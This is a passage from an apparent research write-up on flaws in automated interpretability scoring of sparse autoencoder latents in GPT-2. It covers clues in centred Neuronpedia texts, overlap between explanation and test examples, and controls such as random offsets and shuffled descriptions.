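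Chen also found that Delphi tests descriptions partly on the same examples used to write them. The software resets the random number generator before drawing each set, so for every latent, the explainer had already been shown 10 of the 50 activating test examples. If a description covers a fraction $R$ of new activating texts, the measured fraction is at most $0.2+0.8R$, reached when the description covers all ten of the old ones. For $R=0.75$, this would raise balanced accuracy by at most 0.025. The overlap is too small to explain a good score, but it could matter when two explainers differ by a percentage point or two.

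### Did the clues change any results?

A scorer may not use a clue even when one exists, so Chen looked for items in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 latents had only 16 such items for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating texts without a mark in the centre, and the scorers accepted 9 or 10 of them. The other five were non-activating texts with a mark in the centre, and the scorers rejected them all. The scorers therefore showed no sign of following the centre rule, although 16 items are too few to reveal a weak tendency.

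It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where counting worked well (rank correlation about 0.3), but such latents may also be easier to describe. A control by Heap and colleagues gives some indirect reassurance. It used fuzzing from the same family of software, and Llama 3.1 70B scored close to chance on latents without a pattern, so if the items contained similar clues, Llama evidently made little use of them.

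Training a scorer on such items is riskier. Chen trained a small language model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a latent. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.526 on new latents, but the same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438. On texts cut at random places, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

Chen also tested whether centring the texts changes which latents look best. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It simulated activations for 49 latents, first on Neuronpedia's centred texts and then on texts cut at random places. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the latents ranked similarly in both tests (rank correlation 0.732). The scores on centred texts correlated less strongly (0.512) with those of a rule that always predicts activity in the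 centre. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the test did not show that centring distorted the ranking.

With a correlation of 0.732, many latents could still change rank. The two sets of texts also differ in length and in their share of activating texts, so the comparison can't show how much centring alone changes the average or the ranking. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings, it detected a distortion only when the position of the peak contributed at least 60% of the mixture. A severe distortion is therefore unlikely for this scorer and this SAE, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

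### Removing the clues

Cutting texts at random offsets removes the centre clue. Chen did this with ordinary web text, using 64-token pieces in which the peak was equally likely to be anywhere, and the centre rule's correlation fell to 0.003. An earlier attempt joined four centred texts into a longer one, but this only moved the clue to the middle of each part.

The activations on the new texts must also be computed correctly. GPT-2 processes the first token of any text abnormally, and this SAE was trained on texts that began with a special marker. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's texts without the marker, their median correlation with the published ones was 0.082. With the marker, it was 0.978.

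To remove the clues in the marks, Chen proposes giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities of each pattern of marks in activating and non-activating texts. No rule that reads only the marks can do better than

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac12\Big(1+\frac12\sum_M\big|P_+(M)-P_-(M)\big|\Big),$$

where $M$ runs over all patterns. If the two sets of probabilities are equal, the limit is 0.5. Chen derived this method but hasn't built or scored such items. It also wouldn't make the non-activating texts any harder to tell apart by subject, so a description that is too broad could still score well.

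Researchers can test the scorer, rather than the items, by giving it a shuffled description, one that belongs to another latent, and keeping everything else the same. If the score stays high, the scorer must be getting its answers from something other than the description. On the texts cut at random places, shuffling the descriptions lowered Jev's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of the freely available Llama 3.1 8B from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were clearly using the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues had found the same for detection, but Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs include no such control.

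Chen recommends reporting the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every scorer's score. Chen would count a score as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats that rule with the real description and does no better than the rule with shuffled descriptions. The second condition is more informative. A scorer that gets 0.84 with the right description and 0.50 with a wrong one is using the description, even if some rule gets 0.98 on the same items. The rule's score is still worth reporting because it shows that a higher score on those items needn't mean a better description. However, the rule can only cover clues that someone has thought to look for, and the number of marks remained a clue after the developers stopped centring the texts.

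Neither control would have exposed the latent for "trainers" in the untrained model. Its description could beat every explanation-free rule and fail when shuffled, because it does predict where the latent fires. For that reason, Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline. Researchers who study groups of latents can use a less demanding version. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the effect of changing a labelled group of features with that of changing a random group of the same size, spread over the same layers. If the labelled group has a larger effect, the number of features and their layers can't be the reason.
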